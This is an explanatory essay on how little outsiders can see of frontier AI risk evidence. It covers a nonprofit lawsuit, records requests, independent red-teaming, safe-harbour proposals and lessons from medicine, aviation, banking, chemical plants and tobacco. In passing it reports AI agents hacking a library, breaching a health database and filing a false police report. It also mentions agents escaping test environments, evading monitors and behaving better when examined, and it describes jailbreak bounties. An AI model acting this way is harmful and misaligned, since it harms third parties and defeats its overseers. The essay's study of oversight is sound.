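Company leaders have made some of the most alarming statements about AI, and four American non-profits are now using those statements in court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on November 12. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the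 suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and names five practices the non-profits consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. By the next day, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

The plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) had to build their case from public sources. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face breach, then lists other incidents in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It cites The New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for these three incidents.

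Executives' warnings about AI are better evidence in court than they might seem. A company usually can't exclude its own statements as hearsay, and it has little apparent reason to invent a warning that its product might destroy humanity. But such a warning can also advertise the product to investors as extremely powerful. Even a sincere warning about future AI doesn't show that a particular model on sale today is dangerous, and the plaintiffs don't have the records they would need to show that.

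| What the plaintiffs want to show | What they can cite now | What the companies' files might add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was slow to notice the July breach | Published accounts of the breach | Messages between staff who saw the warnings |
| Loss of control is common | News reports of thousands of events under investigation | Logs that separate serious attacks from trivial ones |
| Leaders knew of the danger | Speeches, essays and interviews | Internal risk estimates, and what leaders did about them |
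| The next models will be dangerous too | System cards and outside evaluations | Unpublished tests and redacted passages |

Court disclosure could supply some of the missing evidence. Plaintiffs in American courts can demand relevant documents from the other side and question its employees under oath. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, testimony by the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever became public in November 2025 and revealed a 52-page memo criticising Altman that Sutskever had prepared for board members. Musk had filed the case in August 2024, so it took about fifteen months for that one document to come out, even though he could afford any lawyer he wanted.

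The non-profits must first defeat the companies' attempts to have the case dismissed. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent resources responding to the practice it complains about, and that ruling may help the non-profits. The defendants will still probably argue that stopping AI research is a job for legislators, and a judge who agreed might dismiss the case before the companies have to hand over any documents.

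If the case goes further, the companies will ask for an order that limits the most sensitive files to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts. The non-profits could then win or lose on evidence that their own members aren't allowed to read. Documents usually become public only if they help decide the case, and a judge can seal even those for a strong enough reason. A settlement could keep nearly all of them private.

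Better access would plausibly have changed what these groups asked for. They want to freeze new model development at five companies, perhaps partly because they can't tell which projects are dangerous. With the kind of evidence METR saw at OpenAI, they could have asked for something narrower, such as an order blocking a particular training run until its monitoring worked. A judge would find that much easier to grant. But some campaigners want a general halt whatever the records contain, so access might not have changed everyone's mind.

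In other cases civil society already had the facts. Anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. Campaigners could complain, but no American law then required one. California's SB 53 now does, but a charity that finds a company breaking it has to persuade the state's Attorney General to act.

### What records requests bring in

Public records requests are cheaper for campaigners than lawsuits, but they cover only documents that governments hold, and often even those are exempt, as with SB 53's reports. In the best-known request of 2026, Protect Democracy asked for documents about the White House's testing framework and was refused.

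Records requests for companies' test results are even less likely to succeed. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, American agencies can withhold commercial information that a company normally keeps private, at least if officials promised to keep it private too. CAISI's testing agreements with AI companies could easily include such promises. An agreement that gives officials more evidence can therefore also allow them to refuse records requests for it.

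Campaigners have more success when they ask about officials' own conduct. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to get the questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on. Officials had created those records, and no company secrets were involved. For the same reasons, a request for the dates on which AISI received each model has a better chance than a request for what it found, although Narayan's January answer suggests that ministers would resist that too. ARIA is exempt from the law, so Onwurah's letter may get more answers about Clifford than a request from any member of the public could.

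### Researchers who test without permission

Independent researchers have an advantage over the other two groups because they can produce their own evidence. Anyone with an account can try to make a public model misbehave, but doing so may break the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that terms of service discourage testing by outsiders. A researcher who loses an account also loses a tool they need for their other AI research. Companies often claim to welcome independent research without explaining which tests they allow.

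Longpre and colleagues also found that enforcement is often lax, but many researchers were still nervous about testing OpenAI's models. An unclear rule can deter careful people without stopping anyone else, and a university lawyer is likely to read it more strictly than the company does. The paper's account of researchers' experiences comes from conversations among its authors and their colleagues. It doesn't count how many people had each problem, so it can't show how common account bans are.

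The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen, who opened new accounts to continue the work and lost those too. Longpre and colleagues observe that AI companies have begun using their terms of service to deter such research, particularly on copyright.

The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from being banned for this work. Since a criminal could also claim to be doing research, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people, or give anyone it bans a proper appeal. More than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal in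 March 2024.

Companies have adopted parts of it. OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that any company can adopt. Google's reward programme for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its rules. The matter remains with the companies, since the US Copyright Office considered a related legal exemption in 2024 and recommended against it, partly because it thought researchers' main problem was the platforms' own rules.

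AI companies have been more willing to invite particular researchers. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single jailbreak to make its ChatGPT agent answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set. Researchers had to apply, and those OpenAI accepted had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. This may well have helped OpenAI fix its safeguards, and it made sense to keep working jailbreaks secret. But other researchers could not learn how many people had tried or how close they came.

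The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That is an overstatement, given AISI's work and the many papers by people who bought an account to test a model. The federation wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would help most with tests that no company has invited.

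Money limits those tests more than the price of a subscription suggests. To show with reasonable confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt is an agent task that costs $5, the total is about $15,000. Showing that the safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would cost about $150,000. METR gets free use of the companies' models for its risk assessments, but doctoral students usually don't.

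Two small, fairly old surveys suggest that people in the field want more outside scrutiny. In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work, and only about 1% considered the existing regulation of AI audits sufficient. Auditors would gain work from stricter rules, which may have influenced their answers. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the leading companies should have third-party audits of their models, but those who didn't reply may have been less keen. Neither survey measured how often researchers gave up on a test because they lacked access, which would be better evidence of the harm done.

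Access would plausibly change estimates of how fast AI research is speeding up. The two versions of the index in METR's November report gave quite different results, and an outside researcher who needs a number for a forecast can't tell which is more accurate. With the evidence that Anthropic redacted, several teams could at least try to find out.

Researchers studying whether people will lose control of AI are probably limited more by the state of the science than by lack of access. AISI has tested unreleased models for years, yet in the letter that Burnham read out it was still "highly uncertain" whether AI could outrun the ability to oversee it. Cotra points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their models may only have learned in training how to do well on them.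 Even with every log from OpenAI and Anthropic, a researcher would still have to invent a test that distinguishes such models from aligned ones.

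## What happened in other industries when access was unequal

Frontier AI is too new for long-term studies of what happens when only some people can see the evidence of risk, but older industries have dealt with this for decades. Airlines, banks, and drug, chemical and cigarette companies have held risk information that outsiders needed. In several cases, researchers later compared what insiders knew with what everyone else could read.

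### Medicines: the trials that doctors never saw

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. But doctors mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, and for many years companies could publish the trials that went well and leave out the rest. The FDA puts its reviews of approved drugs online, so researchers can check the journals against the full record.

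*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants. The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's reading | Trials | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that 48 of them (94%) had gone well. The FDA judged that only 38 of the full set of 74 trials (51%) had. The articles made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did, and made one drug look 69% more effective. The drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, but doctors had an inflated idea of the benefit. The study could not determine whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had turned them down.

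In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that had been publicly registered from the start. The next year, the registration rate rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 law required many trials to be registered and added a public database of basic results.

A 2022 follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). On a standard scale, the newer drugs' effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. That gap of 0.05 was half the gap for the older drugs, and it disappeared when the researchers counted a narrower range of doses. All eight missing or misreported trials concerned two of the four drugs.

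Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. Enforcement was weak, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that sponsors had reported results within the law's one-year deadline for only 41% of the trials it covered, or 64% including late reports.

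The FDA's record of trials is complete because the agency receives the plan for each trial, including its main measure of success, before the trial starts. A company then can't hide the trial or switch to a measure that gave a better result. AI regulators could copy this practice, but SB 53 requires nothing similar for AI evaluations.

A register of AI tests would be harder to run than a register of drug trials. A drug trial usually tests one agreed question, such as whether the drug works better than a placebo, and takes months. An AI developer may run thousands of tests on many versions of a model and change the tests along the way, so the register would probably have to cover only the final tests before a release.

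A bigger problem is how long the comparison took. The FDA approved the first of the 12 older drugs in December 1987, and the comparison came out in January 2008. Doctors had relied on the distorted record for twenty years, far longer than any frontier model stays in use. The comparison was also possible only because the FDA publishes its reviews. Nobody can do the same for AI while the European Commission keeps developers' Model Reports confidential.

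### Aviation: reports without names

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the other airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

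The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect reports of near misses from the whole industry. It recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confide in it because it also punishes those who break its rules, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American pilots' association AOPA. The FAA asked the space agency NASA to run the reporting system, which opened in April 1976.

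According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert an airport or the FAA without saying who reported it. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes all other identifying details, adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

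People who report their own mistakes also get some protection. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a report within ten days.

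By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The effect on flight safety is harder to measure. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Better training, radar and warning systems also contributed to that record, and there is no similar country without a reporting system to compare it with.

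*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analysed 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots. It found that confidential reporting helps airlines learn from incidents, but that opportunities to learn were lacking, especially when a pilot's poor decision caused the incident.

The long run without a major crash ended on January 29, 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls there for years. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Pilots had reported 85 close calls to one airline reporting programme between February 2020 and October 2024, about 18 a year. Radar data showed that helicopters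 on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of airplanes about 67 times a year, so voluntary reports to that programme probably missed most of the close calls.

| Group | Safety information before the collision |
|---|---|
| PSA Airlines, which flew the airliner | Its own pilots' reports and some data on cockpit collision warnings, but no radar-based counts of close encounters |
| US Army | No part in the industry's data-sharing programme, and no requests for FAA data |
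| Other helicopter operators | Largely unaware that their aircraft had set off warnings in airliners |
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Nearly all the available data |

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor in the collision. When one helicopter operator did learn that its aircraft had triggered collision warnings, it changed its procedures.

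But the FAA had the data and still missed the danger. An automated system flagged 874 possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013, local controllers had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, and they recalled getting little explanation of why their proposals failed. Explaining so little can weaken a reporting system, because voluntary reporting works only if people believe it will lead to a response (Pierobon 2026, *Trusting the Process*). The NTSB now wants the FAA to create a public database of close encounters, which would let people outside the agency notice patterns that its staff overlook.

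AI also needs reports of near misses. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports of harm, did not track them. OpenAI's on-call staff, who let a worrying test continue in June 2026, might have been willing to describe that decision to a neutral body with no power to punish them. Like the radar data, the logs that developers keep of what their agents do don't depend on anyone choosing to report.

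Removing names from reports would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about agents escaping from a test environment could come from only a few companies, and each would recognise its own incident. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report hazards, because the hazards endanger them too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work best for dangers that the people reporting and the regulator both want to fix. Most aviation reports are safe to publish, whereas an account of how a model evaded its monitors might have to stay confidential until the developer has fixed the weakness.

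### Banking: secret grades and a published test

American bank supervisors grade each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), based on factors such as its capital and management. The bank's directors learn the grade but may not disclose it to investors or depositors. Supervisors keep the grades secret mainly to prevent bank runs. If customers heard that their bank had a 5, they might all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

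In 2001 Robert DeYoung and colleagues found that examiners' grades of large banks contained information that took several months to show up in the prices of the banks' bonds. But in the 1990s Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found that once a grade was more than about six months old, a statistical model based on banks' regular financial reports usually predicted failure better.

In 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators estimated how much each of the country's 19 largest bank groups would lose by the end of 2010 if the recession deepened. On May 7 they published the results for each group by name. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

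Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied how share prices reacted. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, so they learned little from the names. They had not known the size of each shortfall, and shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors expected.

Markets recovered after the announcement, and by November nine of the ten banks had raised enough capital. Publication probably helped, but the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, which gave investors another reason to be calm.

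Published test results can mislead. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and failed seven. Both Irish banks in the test passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Still, most of the 91 banks had disclosed how much government debt they held, so analysts could redo the calculations with harsher assumptions.

Secrecy has also failed in bank supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this from a Federal Reserve report seven weeks later. If the warnings had been public earlier, depositors might have started the run sooner, or shareholders might have pressured the bank's managers into fixing the problems.

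In banking, as in AI, a small number of companies matter most. A regulator could give every frontier developer the same tests in the same month and publish the results by name, which would make companies much easier to compare than system cards do. The American study also suggests that outsiders most need to know how serious a problem is. OpenAI did not disclose this for GPT-6.1 Astra.

AI risks, however, have no common unit like the dollar. Bank regulators can add up different kinds of loss because they have decades of data on how often borrowers default, but there is no agreed way to add a model's skill at hacking to its tendency to mislead users. A model might also behave better while it is being examined, a problem that doesn't arise with loans.

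The usual argument for keeping bank grades secret is that bad publicity can destroy a sound bank. That argument is weaker for AI, because bad publicity can't make a safe model dangerous and can only draw attackers to a weak one. Like AI evaluators, bank regulators have tried to keep the test itself secret. The Federal Reserve long withheld many details of its stress-test models so that banks could not arrange their finances to pass. In October 2025, after banks had gone to court over the secrecy, it proposed publishing the models for comment.

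### Chemical plants: reading without copying

A 1990 US law led to a rule that plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse their worst possible accident. For a toxic gas, the plant usually assumes that its largest tank empties within ten minutes in weather that keeps the cloud together. It then estimates how far the gas could travel and how many people live within that distance.

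The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered putting the analyses online, but the FBI and others warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. In August 1999 Congress restricted access, and a year later officials settled on a compromise in which the government would provide at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors who show photo identification and sign in can read the analyses for up to ten plants a month, plus those for plants in the area where they live or work. They may take notes but not make copies. The law also provided for qualified researchers to receive the data if they didn't pass it on.

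Little evidence has been published on how many people have used the rooms, but the rules make heavy use unlikely. At ten plants a month, one person would need about a century to read the analyses for the roughly 12,000 plants the programme covers. Someone who lives near a plant can learn the essentials in one visit, but a campaign group can't realistically compare the whole industry.

Officials can make that comparison and publish the total. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (then called the General Accounting Office) used the EPA's data to report that, at 123 plants, a worst-case accident could put more than a million people at risk. The number was of little use to an attacker because it didn't identify the plants, but it gave Congress a good idea of the scale of the danger.

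By contrast, another law made data on routine pollution public, including the names of plants and their yearly releases of toxic chemicals. James Hamilton found that when these data were first published, in June 1989, the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Investors could respond because they could compare companies, which is difficult to do in the reading rooms.

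Even a diligent visitor learns only about the dangers the rule covers. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its accident plan dealt with ammonia, but the substance that exploded was ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list for the programme.

This industry is the closest of the five to AI testing for biological weapons or hacking, because its analyses could also cause harm if they spread. A reading room could let legislators' staff and vetted researchers study a long risk report without taking away a copy. It would protect a short, working jailbreak much less well, because a visitor could memorise it or write it down.

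Chemical plants change slowly, and most update their risk management plans only every five years, but a report on a frontier model could be out of date within months. A plant's neighbours have an obvious claim to see its risk analysis, but a frontier model can affect people almost anywhere, so location can't determine who gets to read about it.

### Tobacco and the other cases in California's report

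Tobacco companies withheld evidence that smoking was harmful and also encouraged doubt about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes independent studies from the 1950s that linked smoking to lung cancer, including a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm. One executive stated, "Doubt is our product." The companies emphasised uncertainty in public and supported research organisations that called for more studies.

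The tobacco companies' deception worked for a long time. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on each pack, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this instead of a stronger warning, and they also opposed a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on packs. In 1998, after lawsuits had exposed the deception, the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories. Their payments over the first 25 years were estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion.

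Secrecy explains only part of the delay, since the link with cancer was public well before governments took strong action. In the 1950s, the companies' files would have mattered mainly by ending the argument, because a company can't easily call a danger unproven when its own scientists have confirmed it.

Energy companies behaved similarly. From the 1960s to the 1980s they did sophisticated climate research. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

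The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Their known behaviour is also milder. Anthropic's public and confidential statements about the speed of its research were at least consistent, whereas the tobacco and energy companies contradicted their own findings. The cases from other industries also can't show how often companies hide risks, because historians know most about those that lawsuits and leaks exposed.

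Outsiders are worse off with AI in one respect. Doctors could study smokers and climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without any company's help. Outsiders can't study a model that its developer uses only internally, so there may be no independent research to contradict a false statement about it. This strengthens the report's case for having third parties verify what companies say.

Its account of the early internet describes a different failure, in which the warnings were public. A 1976 article in a computing journal discussed 339 computer crimes and explained why existing systems were hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had pointed out the weaknesses long before, but policymakers kept responding to individual incidents and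 did not fix the underlying design.

The report also has more encouraging examples. US regulators evaluate pesticides using detailed toxicity studies and review their decisions as the science changes, and farmers still get products that work. California's strict building codes have not stopped people from building homes. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. Seat belts now save more than 8,900 lives a year. According to the report, society probably does not have that much time to settle the rules for AI, and although people can choose to wear a seat belt or quit smoking, nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.
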